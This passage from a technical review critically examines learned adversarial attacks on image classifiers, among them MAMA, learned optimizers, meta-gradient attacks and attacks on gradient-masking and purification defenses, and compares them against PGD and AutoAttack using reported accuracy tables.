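The two experiments appear to use the same settings. Both used 20 steps of size 2/255. Yang and colleagues do not restate the loss for the held-out test, but the results are consistent only with the margin loss. With cross-entropy, PGD leaves 57.89% accuracy on the Pre-training defense, a full point above any of the held-out results for that defense.

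MAMA was stronger than both simpler methods on every defense, by 4 to 10 images out of 10,000. Replacing AWP with HYDRA in the training set changed no result by more than two images. Compared with PGD, though, MAMA fooled the Pre-training classifier on only three more images and tied on FastAT. An optimizer trained on one defense beat PGD there by about 15 images, but on a new defense it was 7 to 9 images worse than PGD. Joint training was also weaker than PGD. MAMA's training apparently prevents this drop below PGD, but it gives almost none of the advantage of training on the target defense.

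Even the three-image advantage over PGD is doubtful. Repeat runs of Basic Meta-Attack differed by up to two images. Yang and colleagues also tested different training settings on the Pre-training defense, so it was not entirely unseen if those tests guided their choice of settings. With μ at 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, MAMA left accuracy at 56.79%, 56.77%, 56.76% and 56.77%, so only the chosen value of 1 beat PGD by more than one image. Holding out two or three of the four defenses instead of one gave 56.78% and 56.80%, both worse than PGD.

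The Pre-training classifier also has the same architecture as some of the training defenses, a wide residual network with 28 layers. FastAT uses a much smaller ResNet-18, which none of the training defenses used. MAMA did slightly better on the architecture it had seen in training, but two defenses are too few to draw a conclusion from the difference.

### From CIFAR-10 to larger problems

Yang and colleagues then applied a MAMA optimizer trained on CIFAR-10 to other datasets without retraining it. They ran it for 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each restart began with output diversified initialization, which perturbs the image to move the logits in a random direction. This gives more varied starting points than random noise does.

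MAMA reduced the accuracy of three CIFAR-100 classifiers by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 points more than AutoAttack did. On ImageNet, it beat AutoAttack by 0.05 points on one classifier and matched it on the other. These gains are about as small as MAMA's gains on CIFAR-10, so the optimizer still worked when the dataset, image size and number of classes changed. It presumably helped that the optimizer treats every pixel value separately.

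It is less clear that the learned optimizer caused the gains. For these two datasets, Yang and colleagues do not report results for the same attack with 20 restarts but with PGD's update rule instead of the learned one. That version might have matched AutoAttack.

Every defense in these experiments used adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues focused on because it was the most robust approach. The results therefore cover new weights, architectures and datasets, but not a new kind of defense.

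### Holding out images instead of defenses

Universal perturbations have to work on unseen images, much as these attacks have to work on unseen defenses. *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhao, Ram and colleagues, 2022) gave the attacker four images, two from each of two classes, to compute a single pattern, then tested that pattern on four other images from the same classes. PGD overfits badly in this setting. On CIFAR-10, its patterns fooled the classifier on all four images used to compute them but on less than 30% of the new ones.

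Their learned fine-tuner is a recurrent network with ten hidden units that builds the pattern step by step from the four available images. As in MAMA, training measures success on what the attack did not use. If θₖ(φ) is the pattern after k steps on the available images, training chooses φ to minimize

Σₖ wₖ · F( θₖ(φ); new images )

where F falls as the attack succeeds and rises with the size of the pattern. A standard learned optimizer minimizes the same sum on the available images.

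Training requires the derivative of each pattern with respect to φ. In an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Fine-Tuner for Incongruous Few-Shot Learning*, derive it one step at a time. Let Gₖ be the derivative of the pattern and Hₖ the derivative of the network's memory. Then

Gₖ₊₁ = Gₖ − A · (∂g/∂θ) · Gₖ − B · Hₖ − C

A, B and C are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the gradient it receives, its memory and its own weights. The factor ∂g/∂θ, the second derivative that Andrychowicz and colleagues ignored, describes how the classifier's gradient g changes as the pattern changes. When the attack estimates g from the classifier's outputs, as in Zhao and colleagues' black-box experiments, computing this factor requires only first derivatives.

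They trained the network on 1,000 small MNIST problems, then tested it on 100 new problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of new images on which each attack fooled the classifier. The singular-vector attack is a fixed method that computes the pattern from the classifier's internal features.

| Attack | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
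| PGD | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Singular-vector attack | 63 | 42 | 38 |
| Standard learned optimizer | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Learned fine-tuner | 100 | 50 | 48 |

Changing the dataset halved the fine-tuner's success rate, and also switching from LeNet to VGG-11 lowered it by only two more points. The standard learned optimizer fell slightly below the fixed singular-vector attack. Both trained networks had looked perfect on MNIST, so their results on familiar problems did not predict the drop.

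When Zhao and colleagues trained on problems from both datasets, the fine-tuner reached 100% on each within 100 steps, and the standard optimizer reached 77% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The drop therefore does not mean that ten hidden units are too few for CIFAR-10. Training on more varied problems helped far more on CIFAR-10 than changing the objective had.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the training gradients of the two methods differ by at most

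√2 · G · σ · √(1/n + 1/m)

where G limits the size of the gradients, σ measures how much they vary between images, and n and m are the numbers of available and new images. With four of each, the last factor is 0.71, and with 400 of each it is 0.07. Holding out images should therefore make little difference when the attacker has plenty of them. Since this is only an upper limit, it does not prove that the difference is large with four.

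None of the classifiers in this test had a defense. The attack penalized large patterns but did not cap their size, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often it would succeed within a fixed budget.

### Why learned optimizers fail on new problems

This kind of failure can set in abruptly, as research on optimizers that train neural networks shows. In *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) repeated Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiment with an LSTM trained to optimize a small digit classifier for 100 steps. They then ran the LSTM for 1,000 steps. It was faster than the hand-designed optimizers around step 100, but the hand-designed optimizers later caught up and reached much lower losses.

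The table gives the training loss summed over 1,000 steps, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Learned LSTM | Adam | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with sigmoid activation | 301 | 327 | 365 |
| Two hidden layers | 338 | 403 | 638 |
| Twice as wide | 287 | 219 | 335 |
| ReLU activation | 791 | 273 | 317 |

Switching to ReLU made the problem easier for both hand-designed optimizers and nearly tripled the loss of the learned one.

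Part of the explanation is that the network learns what to output only for the gradients that occur during training, so its output for other gradients may not be useful.

Errors can also build up because, unlike an image classifier's, an optimizer's output determines its next input. A poor step leads to a point that training never visited, where the gradient may be even less like those seen in training. The optimizer's memory also carries the error forward. Running the optimizer for more steps than in training makes this worse, because the training objective does not include what happens after the last training step.

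A learned optimizer cannot diverge when attacking an image as it can when training a network, because the projection keeps every image within the perturbation budget. This limit may be why a transferred optimizer lost to PGD by only a few images in Yang and colleagues' test.

### Adaptation, fallbacks and constraints

An evaluator with white-box access can continue training the attack on the new defense. Yang and colleagues' results suggest how much this could help. The Pre-training defense's accuracy was 0.11 points lower against an optimizer trained on it from the start than against MAMA, and for FastAT the difference was 0.15 points. A few rounds of further training would probably recover part of that difference. But they would also use gradient computations that could go toward more PGD steps or restarts, and the evaluator would lose most of the convenience of a ready-made attack.

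In case the learned attack works poorly on a new defense, the evaluator can also run PGD and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail. The measured accuracy then cannot be higher than under PGD alone. Twenty steps of each attack use forty gradients in total, so a fair comparison gives PGD alone forty steps.

The attack can also choose between the two rules at every step. It computes the image that each rule would produce, checks the loss on both and keeps the better one. This requires extra forward passes but no extra gradients. However, it rejects any learned step that gives up some loss now to gain more later, and such steps are the main advantage a network with memory could have over PGD.

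The third remedy is to restrict what the network can do. Xiong and Hsieh do this by removing the biases, and Basic Meta-Attack uses a penalty that keeps it near PGD. Any rescaling of the gradients is also a restriction. A stricter one would require every step to form an acute angle with the gradient, so that a small enough step always raises the loss. Each restriction prevents some bad behavior on new problems but also leaves the network less freedom to improve on PGD.

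### Searching for a formula

The most extreme form of this constraint leaves no trained weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues searched for update rules that are short mathematical expressions. Each expression combines terms such as the current gradient g, running averages of it, constants and schedules that shrink over time, using operations such as addition, logarithm and sign. PGD's rule, sign(g), is one of the simplest of these expressions.

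The expressions form a tree in which each branch adds an operation. At each of four levels, the search completes 32 random expressions, tests them as optimizers and follows the branch with the best average, for a total of 128 tests. Most random expressions make poor optimizers, so before testing an expression, the search applies it to random vectors and discards it unless the output's average cosine similarity with the input is above 0.15. It also discards expressions that are mathematically equivalent to earlier ones.

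For attacks, Wang, Xiong and colleagues searched on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which took about a day on a single graphics card. One of the rules they found was

log| c + sign(g) |

where c falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during the attack. Halfway through, c = 0.5, and the rule gives log 1.5 = 0.41 for a positive gradient and log 0.5 = −0.69 for a negative one. At the end both values are zero. At the very start, a negative gradient gives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so the projection would put that pixel straight at the lower edge of the budget. The rule is essentially PGD with shrinking steps that darken pixels faster than they brighten them. It is hard to see why the asymmetry would help, but shrinking steps are a known improvement and part of AutoAttack's version of PGD.

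They then tried their discovered optimizer on eight other classifiers, with 100 steps and one run per image. It fooled the classifiers on 0.37 to 0.90 percentage points more of the images than PGD did. Its average gain over AutoAttack's version of PGD was 0.05 points (ranging from 0 to 0.11), less than half its 0.13-point gain on the classifier used in the search.

The rule's gain over plain PGD is larger than any gain MAMA achieved on a held-out defense. The two aren't directly comparable, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose the rule's step size with a search on 1,000 test images and ran five times as many steps. The comparison with AutoAttack's version of PGD is more informative, and the two perform about equally. The rule probably transferred better than an LSTM with thousands of weights because a search over 128 candidates has little room to overfit. These classifiers, too, were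 all adversarially trained.

### Meta-learning without training

Some attacks use a similar split between models but train nothing. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, used it to improve transfer from surrogates to a target that the attacker cannot inspect. The attack, MGAA, has a collection of ten surrogate models. At each iteration it draws six at random, attacks five of them together for several steps, and then takes one more step on the sixth. It adds only that last step to the image:

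xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (last step on the sixth model)

The reasoning is the same as for MAMA, with the image in place of the network's weights. Let J₅ be the loss on the five models and J₆ the loss on the sixth. For one small step of size α, the attack raises approximately

J₆(x) + α ∇J₅(x) · ∇J₆(x)

The second term favors images where the models' gradients agree, since a direction that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model. The term is a dot product, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity, so it also favors images where the gradients are large. The attack computes the last gradient without differentiating through the earlier steps, so it optimizes this objective only approximately.

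In targeted attacks on ImageNet, adding MGAA to a fixed attack called DIM raised its average success rate on five unseen models from 19.4% to 47.9%. The unseen models in the untargeted tests included several other kinds of defense. These were the success rates for the fixed attack TI-DIM.

| Unseen model | TI-DIM | With MGAA |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, ImageNet | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.7 | 68.8 |
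| Generative classifier, CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| ADP, CIFAR-10 | 96.9 | 98.6 |

The k-WTA defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and ADP trains several networks to make different errors. Both had already failed almost completely against the fixed attack, so they are not a hard test. The gains on other defenses took more computing time, with MGAA needing 67 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 19. But Yuan and colleagues report that MGAA still succeeded more often than the fixed attack when they cut iterations until the times were nearly equal.

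MGAA's results show that holding out a model can help an attack transfer when the attacker cannot obtain the target's gradient. MAMA receives that gradient at every step, so holding out a model can add much less. MGAA is also a fixed attack, because it keeps nothing from one image to the next, so its results do not show that training helps on unseen defenses.

### When one attack can fool a whole class of models

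Many models can each be vulnerable to some attack even if no single attack works on all of them. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) studies when such a shared attack must exist. It models attackers and defenders as circuits, whose size measures how much they can compute.

A transferable attack in this sense produces a batch of inputs without access to any model. Every defender up to a certain size must get a large share of the batch wrong and be unable to tell the batch from natural inputs. A defense publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, which may use a private random string. For every attacker up to a certain size, either the model must answer mostly correctly on the attacker's inputs, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

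For any classification task that a circuit of size roughly √S can learn, there is provably an attack of size about S that works on all defenders smaller than about √S, a defense of size about S that withstands all attackers smaller than about √S, or both. If S = 10¹² and constants are ignored, the stronger side has a trillion units of computation and the weaker side has fewer than a million.

The proof treats the problem as a game, represented by a table with a row for every small attacker circuit and a column for every small defender circuit. Each entry is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly, plus the defender's advantage in telling that input from a natural one. The attacker minimizes this sum and the defender maximizes it. By the min-max theorem, each side has a best random mixture of circuits, and a mixture of only a few circuits comes close to it.

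If the attacker's mixture keeps the entry low against every defender, it is a transferable attack. Otherwise, the defender's mixture becomes a defense. The defense publishes an ordinary trained classifier and flips a private coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or those on which the mixture and the classifier disagree. Disagreement reveals an error only because each input has one correct label. Generative tasks can have many valid answers, and under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct one that has neither an attack nor a defense of this kind when the gap in computation is a little less than quadratic.

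Encryption also gives a simple example of a transferable attack. Suppose each natural input contains a public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit, and the label is the encrypted bit. Anyone can learn this task by reading the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and writes a second, independent random bit beside it. A defender who cannot break the encryption gets about half of these inputs wrong and cannot tell them from natural ones.

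*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), an earlier paper they build on, allowed a third possibility, a watermark that lets the model's owner prove ownership. It also proved that some tasks have no transferable attack. If a task has bounded VC dimension, which limits how complicated its possible labelings can be, a defense exists even against attackers with unlimited computation.

The guarantees are numerically modest. For one choice of constants, the attack makes every small defender wrong on at least 21% of inputs, with flag rates that differ by at most two percentage points. Otherwise, there is a defense, but it may still be wrong on 54% of the inputs in an attack it does not detect. The inputs can also be anything, whereas an adversarial example must stay within ε of a natural image.

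Among learned attacks, a generator is the closest match to the attacker in the proof, since neither receives anything from the target. The proof shows that a suitable mixture of attackers exists, but it does not give a way to train a generator. Gluch and colleagues describe the mixture as the theoretical counterpart of attacks on an ensemble of surrogates.

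## Defenses that give the attack misleading gradients

Yang and colleagues tested their optimizers only on defenses that used adversarial training, which usually leaves a classifier's gradients usable. Gradient masking removes the usable gradients that a learned optimizer depends on, and probably no amount of training could make up for that.

### The argument

Premise 1: During an attack, a learned optimizer gets information about the defense only from the gradients it receives.

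Premise 2: A masking defense removes from those gradients whatever would lead to an adversarial example.

Conclusion: However long it trains, the optimizer can find the adversarial examples only by luck.

The first premise is true of the optimizers built by Yang and colleagues and by Xiong and Hsieh. These optimizers receive only the current gradient and their memory of earlier gradients, and after training their weights are the same for every defense.

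If two defenses return the same gradient at every image the attack reaches, the optimizer ends at the same image on both. It starts both attacks from the same image with an empty memory, so it takes the same first step, and every later gradient and step also match.

Suppose we multiply the scores of the two toy classifiers from earlier, 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.8 and 4x₁ + 6x₂ − 4, by 1,000. The cross-entropy gradient at the image (0.50, 0.40) then rounds to zero for both. An image that fools both classifiers must make both scores negative, so the sum of the original scores, 8x₁ − 3.2, must also be negative. That requires x₁ below 0.40, but the budget only allows values down to 0.45. An optimizer that treats the two classifiers identically must therefore fail on at least one, whatever its weights are.

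### What happens when the gradient is zero

Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer has no biases, so if the gradient is zero and the memory is empty, the new memory h and the direction g are both zero:

h = tanh(U · 0 + W · 0) = 0

g = tanh(V · 0) = 0

The image does not move and the memory stays empty, so the second step has the same inputs as the first, and every later step is also zero, whatever the values of the 120 weights. Xiong and Hsieh start from the clean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, so the attack would return almost exactly the clean image.

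Adding the biases b₁ and b₂ back makes the image move:

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(W hₜ + b₂)

gₜ = tanh(V hₜ₊₁ + b₁)

But these equations don't depend on the pixel, the image or the defense. All 3,072 copies of the network share their weights and start with an empty memory, so they output the same number. The attack can only brighten or darken the whole image evenly until pixels reach the edge of the budget. In the first toy classifier, adding c to both pixels changes the score from 0.4 to 0.4 − 2c. Within the budget, the score is at least 0.3, so the classifier still outputs "cat" even though an adversarial example exists.

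PGD does no better, and its result depends on how the sign of zero is defined. Xiong and Hsieh define it as 1, which would make PGD brighten every pixel equally. Most software uses 0, which would leave the image at its random start.

### Testing the premises

Gradients that are exactly zero are rare, and they often come from the loss rather than the classifier. After the first toy classifier's score is multiplied by 1,000, the margin loss is −1,000 times the original score, and its gradient, (−4,000, +6,000), has the right signs. An attacker can therefore recover the missing information by changing the loss, and a learned optimizer can use it as easily as PGD can.

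More often the gradient is just small. Xiong and Hsieh's learned optimizer takes shorter steps when gradients are small, but PGD does not. This kind of masking could therefore stop the learned optimizer and leave PGD unaffected, unless the attacker rescales the gradients.

If a defense adds randomness, a single gradient may be nearly useless even when the average of many is informative. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 gradients does 84% of the time. The hand-designed remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages several gradients computed at the same image with fresh randomness. A learned optimizer's memory might do something similar across steps, as Ruan and colleagues' network did with noisy estimates from queries. However,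 the image changes between steps, so the memory would be averaging gradients from different images.

Gradients can also be wrong in a consistent way. If a defense reversed the sign of every gradient, PGD would walk away from the adversarial examples, but an optimizer could undo the reversal with a single negative weight. It might seem enough to include such a defense in the training set. But Xiong and Hsieh and Yang and colleagues train their optimizers by backpropagation, where the loss at step t contributes

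wₜ · (∂x′ₜ/∂φ)ᵀ ∇L(f(x′ₜ), y)

to the gradient for φ. The last factor is the defense's own gradient. If it is zero, the step teaches the optimizer nothing, and if it is reversed, training pushes φ the wrong way. In Yang and colleagues' version, the penalty for departing from PGD would still work, so the optimizer would learn to copy an attack that fails.

An attacker could avoid this by training without gradients, for instance by making small random changes to φ and keeping those that raise the average loss. That seems feasible with 120 weights. The resulting optimizer would still need to tell a defense that reverses its gradients from one that doesn't. It could do this by checking the loss after a step along the gradient, since a fall would show that the gradient is misleading. The first premise doesn't cover an optimizer that also receives the loss, or an attack such as Meta Square Attack,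 which uses only the model's scores.

The argument therefore holds for an optimizer that receives only uninformative gradients, but attackers have several ways to avoid this limitation. Neither paper shows how well a trained optimizer would cope with real gradient masking. Xiong and Hsieh report attacks only on undefended and adversarially trained classifiers, and Yang and colleagues only on adversarially trained ones. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of attack.

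### Random scores and a trained agent

A defense can also hide information from an attacker who uses scores. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) tests a defense that reports the true confidence for the predicted label but replaces all the other confidences with random numbers. These numbers change with every query but always add up to the same total as the confidences they replace. Unlike defenses such as randomized smoothing, this one does not randomize the image or the gradients.

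The attacker was a reinforcement learning agent that changed up to 32 pixels, one at a time, in a small photograph of a traffic sign. At each step it chose one of 1,024 pixels and one of eight intensities. It lost 1 point per change, gained 10 if the classifier made a mistake, and lost 10 if it ran out of changes. Bakos and colleagues trained separate agents that received the label alone, the label with its confidence, all the true confidences, or the partly random confidences.

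The random numbers slowed the agents' learning at first. After about 24 hours of training, success rates with all four kinds of information were within one or two percentage points of each other, at about 74% on a ResNet-18, 83% on a DenseNet-121 and 73% on a MobileNetV2. This is expected because the reward depends only on the label, and an agent that received only the label did about as well. An agent can learn to ignore a useless input if it also has a useful one.

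Bakos and colleagues emphasize cases where the noise helped the attacker. On one class of signs, the MobileNetV2 agent with random confidences succeeded about 16 points more often than the agents with accurate ones. They suggest that the noise works like adversarial training for the agent. Chance is a simpler explanation. The noisy condition was best for the attacker by at least one point in only 7 of the 129 combinations of class and classifier, and each agent appears to have been trained only once.

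The experiment shows that a learned attack can get past this defense, but Bakos and colleagues did not run a fixed attack for comparison, so it does not show that learning was necessary. Their success rates also include failures from early in training, and the agent trained on the same classifier it was attacking. The rates therefore do not measure how a finished agent performs on a new defense.

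### A network in place of the defense's gradients

Some defenses process the image before classification. If g is the processing step and f the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss L(f(g(x)), y), and g may make it unreliable. Athalye and colleagues use g itself in the forward pass but replace it with an approximation in the backward pass. The simplest approximation returns its input unchanged. A more elaborate one is a network trained to imitate g.

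An imitation can give more useful gradients than the original. Take g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1,000x), which never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1,000x), swings between −9 and 11 over tiny distances, so the gradient is correct at each point but useless for an attack that takes steps of ordinary size. If the imitation simply returns x, its derivative is 1 everywhere, which gives the right direction for any step larger than the ripples.

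In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on defenses that compress and then reconstruct an image. To imitate each defense, they trained a U-Net, a standard network that turns one image into another, to reproduce the defense's output. The table gives the percent accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. For JPEG, the "own gradients" come from a smooth version of the format.

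| Compression method | No attack | Own gradients | Unchanged-input approximation | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior comes very close to satisfying the second premise. Even 400 steps of PGD with Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at 78.92%, and accuracy was 79.22% when Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random vectors. A learned optimizer given the same gradients would very likely fail too. The U-Net succeeded because it got its information from the defense's outputs.

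The U-Net gave a stronger attack than the fixed approximation on every defense in the table, but it beat the defense's own gradients only on Hyperprior and JPEG. The defense's own gradients were clearly better on HiFiC and CRDR, which add plausible detail to replace what compression removed. An evaluator would therefore need to try both the U-Net and the defense's own gradients.

The U-Net is not quite a learned attack, because it is trained to imitate accurately, not to fool the classifier, and PGD still chooses the steps. A learned optimizer could take the U-Net's gradients as input, which would separate getting a useful gradient from using it well. Räber and colleagues did not test this combination.

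They conclude that realistic reconstruction gives CRDR real robustness and not just masked gradients. This is probably partly true, but ten steps were too few to measure how much of the robustness is real. On a 5,000-image sample, the high-realism version had 36.10% accuracy after ten steps and 19.22% after 400.

### Purifiers with shared weaknesses

Compression is one form of purification, which tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before classification. Diffusion purifiers do this by adding random noise and then removing it with an image-generating model. Their gradients are noisy and often take too much memory to compute, so an attacker may prefer not to use them.

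Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked eight purifiers without using their gradients or querying them. They ran PGD through a ninth purifier, a diffusion purifier called DDIM with only three denoising steps. At each of 40 attack steps, they averaged five gradients computed with different random noise. They then passed the finished images through the other eight purifiers, each followed by the same ResNet-50.

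The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the system at a budget of 4/255. The last column averages all eight purifiers and leaves out the undefended classifier, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues include in their headline figure of 80.4%.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure | ContrastDiff | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the classifier alone | 31.4 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
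| Through DDIM, treated as returning its input unchanged | 77.6 | 54.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Through DDIM, one gradient per step | 86.6 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| Through DDIM, average of five gradients | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.5 |

Treating DDIM as if it returned its input worked fairly well against the filter and JPEG, which change an image only slightly, but poorly against DiffPure and ContrastDiff. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the approximation is inaccurate for diffusion purifiers because they substantially alter even a clean image.

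Averaging five gradients instead of using one raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points, which supports the idea that random noise hides useful information without destroying it. Averaging also required five times as many gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned memory could get a similar benefit from one gradient per step.

The choice of surrogate mattered even more. When the mean filter replaced DDIM as the surrogate, the attack still fooled every system that used a mean filter, but it fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a weak purifier leaves many pixels open to attack, and that a stronger one then cleans most of them. To measure this, they added random noise to images and mapped which pixels still varied after each purifier was applied. The maps were positively correlated for every pair of purifiers, but the correlation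 also rises when two purifiers suppress the same pixels, so it doesn't measure shared weaknesses alone.

All the attacks on the purifiers were fixed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried FAP, which they label generative, but only on classifiers. In the February 2026 benchmark discussed earlier, generators did far worse on DiffPure than the best fixed attacks, but they were trained on an undefended classifier and so could not learn which perturbations survive purification. Training a generator through DDIM would be a fairer test. The attack's main drawback is that it takes 2.3 minutes per image, and a trained generator would save time overall if the attacker had enough images to offset the training time.

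### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense with no processing step. During training, the classifier draws a label at random, half the time from its own probabilities and half the time from all labels equally. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy when the draw is correct and zero otherwise, so the method amounts to ordinary training that skips images at random. Training also runs for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, which may account for part of the defense's effect.

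On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 88.50% accuracy on clean images and 55.77% under PGD, compared with 90.74% and 5.00% for the ordinary version. The PGD attack limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 7, enough to change every pixel value by about 32/255. It would be very surprising if half of all images had no adversarial example within a limit this large.

The reinforcement-trained classifier's gradients were far from zero, with an average length of 1.95 before the attack, compared with 2.16 for the ordinary classifier. But their direction was less consistent. On the ordinary classifier, the cosine similarity between one attack gradient and the next was about 0.8, so the steps added up. On the reinforcement-trained classifier it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3. Steps that all pointed the same way would take the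 image to the edge of the budget after 24 steps, but 250 steps all at right angles to one another would move it only 0.3 × √250 = 4.7.

Zou and colleagues also prove that smaller gradients lower the upper bound on how much an attack can increase the loss. The proof is correct, but the bound is a poor measure of robustness because a classifier can shrink its gradients by rescaling its logits, which changes none of its decisions.

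In a separate test, the reinforcement-trained classifier kept 48.84% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly, but only 8.29% on adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary classifier. So at least 40% of the test images had an adversarial example that the direct attack missed. Adding adversarial training helped, but direct PGD still overestimated the classifier's robustness. The combined defense kept 46.91% accuracy under direct PGD and 22.56% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

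Fixed attacks on the classifier itself also removed nearly all of its advantage. Its accuracy was 16.71% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 15.42% for the ordinary classifier. Under Square Attack, the accuracies were 11.96% and 11.6%. These tests apparently used a smaller budget than the PGD test, but Zou and colleagues report that the gap under plain PGD persisted at smaller budgets.

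AutoAttack's version of PGD finds adversarial examples using gradients from the same classifier, so those gradients must have contained enough information, which plain PGD used badly. A learned optimizer has its best chance against this kind of masking, because a memory of earlier gradients can cancel out the back-and-forth movement. A generator trained on the ordinary classifier might also do well, since it needs no gradients from the defended one. Zou and colleagues report results only for fixed attacks. AutoAttack's version of PGD already handles this defense without training, so a learned optimizer would have to beat that attack, not just plain PGD, to show that training helps.

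## Whether learned attacks find failures that fixed attacks miss

A learned attack can improve on AutoAttack by reaching the same result faster, by lowering average accuracy further, or by causing misclassifications on images where AutoAttack fails. Papers on learned attacks often don't distinguish between these improvements, but each needs its own evidence.

### Three claims

Claim 1: The learned attack reaches a given robust accuracy with less computation.

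Claim 2: With equal computation, the learned attack leaves a lower robust accuracy.

Claim 3: The learned attack breaks inputs that no fixed attack breaks.

To support Claim 1, an evaluator has to run both attacks at several lengths and include the computation used for training, unless many later attacks share it. For Claim 2, one accuracy figure per attack is enough, as long as both attacks use the same images and the same amount of computation, and the difference in accuracy is larger than the variation between repeat runs. For Claim 3, the evaluator has to record which images each attack succeeded on.

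Average accuracy does give part of this record. If F is the set of images that a fixed attack breaks and L is the set that a learned attack breaks, then

|L \ F| ≥ |L| − |F|

where L \ F contains the images in L that are not in F. If the fixed attack breaks 4,000 images and the learned attack 4,010, at least ten of the learned attack's successes are new. There may be many more, because the learned attack could break 300 images that the fixed attack misses and miss 290 that it breaks.

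The bound applies to only one fixed attack at a time. Suppose a second fixed attack breaks 20 images that the first one misses. Together they break 4,020, and the averages alone can't rule out that these include all 4,010 images the learned attack breaks.

Claim 3 only makes sense for a stated amount of computation. Without a limit it is never true, because a fixed attack that keeps restarting from random points within the perturbation budget will eventually find a misclassified image if there is one, although in 3,072 dimensions this could take impractically long. The right control is a second run of the fixed attack, since two runs of PGD from different random starts also break slightly different images. If the second run breaks 12 images that the first missed and the learned attack breaks 15, training has added about three.

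### MAMA against AutoAttack

The largest comparison of a learned optimizer with AutoAttack covers 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Yang and colleagues ran MAMA with the same settings as on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: 100 steps and 20 restarts from the varied starting points of output diversified initialization (ODI). They trained MAMA on the first four defenses. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under attack, in percent. The PGD column shows results for PGD with the margin loss and ordinary random starts, and the ODI column shows results for the same kind of attack with ODI's starting points.

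| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack | ODI | MAMA | MAMA's gain over ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.50 | 60.04 | 60.10 | 59.98 | 0.12 |
| Unlabeled | 60.61 | 59.53 | 59.65 | 59.50 | 0.15 |
| HYDRA | 58.19 | 57.20 | 57.24 | 57.12 | 0.12 |
| TRADES | 53.95 | 53.09 | 53.09 | 53.02 | 0.07 |
| Pre-training | 56.36 | 54.94 | 54.96 | 54.81 | 0.15 |
| BoT | 55.53 | 54.39 | 54.34 | 54.24 | 0.10 |
| AT-HE | 55.27 | 53.74 | 53.79 | 53.70 | 0.09 |
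| Overfitting | 55.10 | 53.42 | 53.42 | 53.37 | 0.05 |
| SAT | 54.39 | 53.34 | 53.42 | 53.27 | 0.15 |
| LS | 54.44 | 53.00 | 52.72 | 52.60 | 0.12 |
| YOPO | 46.88 | 44.87 | 44.94 | 44.82 | 0.12 |
| FastAT | 45.88 | 43.41 | 43.50 | 43.32 | 0.18 |

MAMA beat AutoAttack on all 12 classifiers, by 0.03 to 0.40 percentage points, and used about 2,000 passes through the classifier per image instead of 7,400. These results are weaker support for the first two claims than they appear, because ODI, a fixed method that needs no training, already tied or beat AutoAttack on four of the classifiers. On LS, where MAMA's lead over AutoAttack was largest, ODI accounts for 0.28 of the 0.40 points. Training could account only for MAMA's lead over ODI, which was 0.05 to 0.18 points, or 5 to 18 images out of 10,000.

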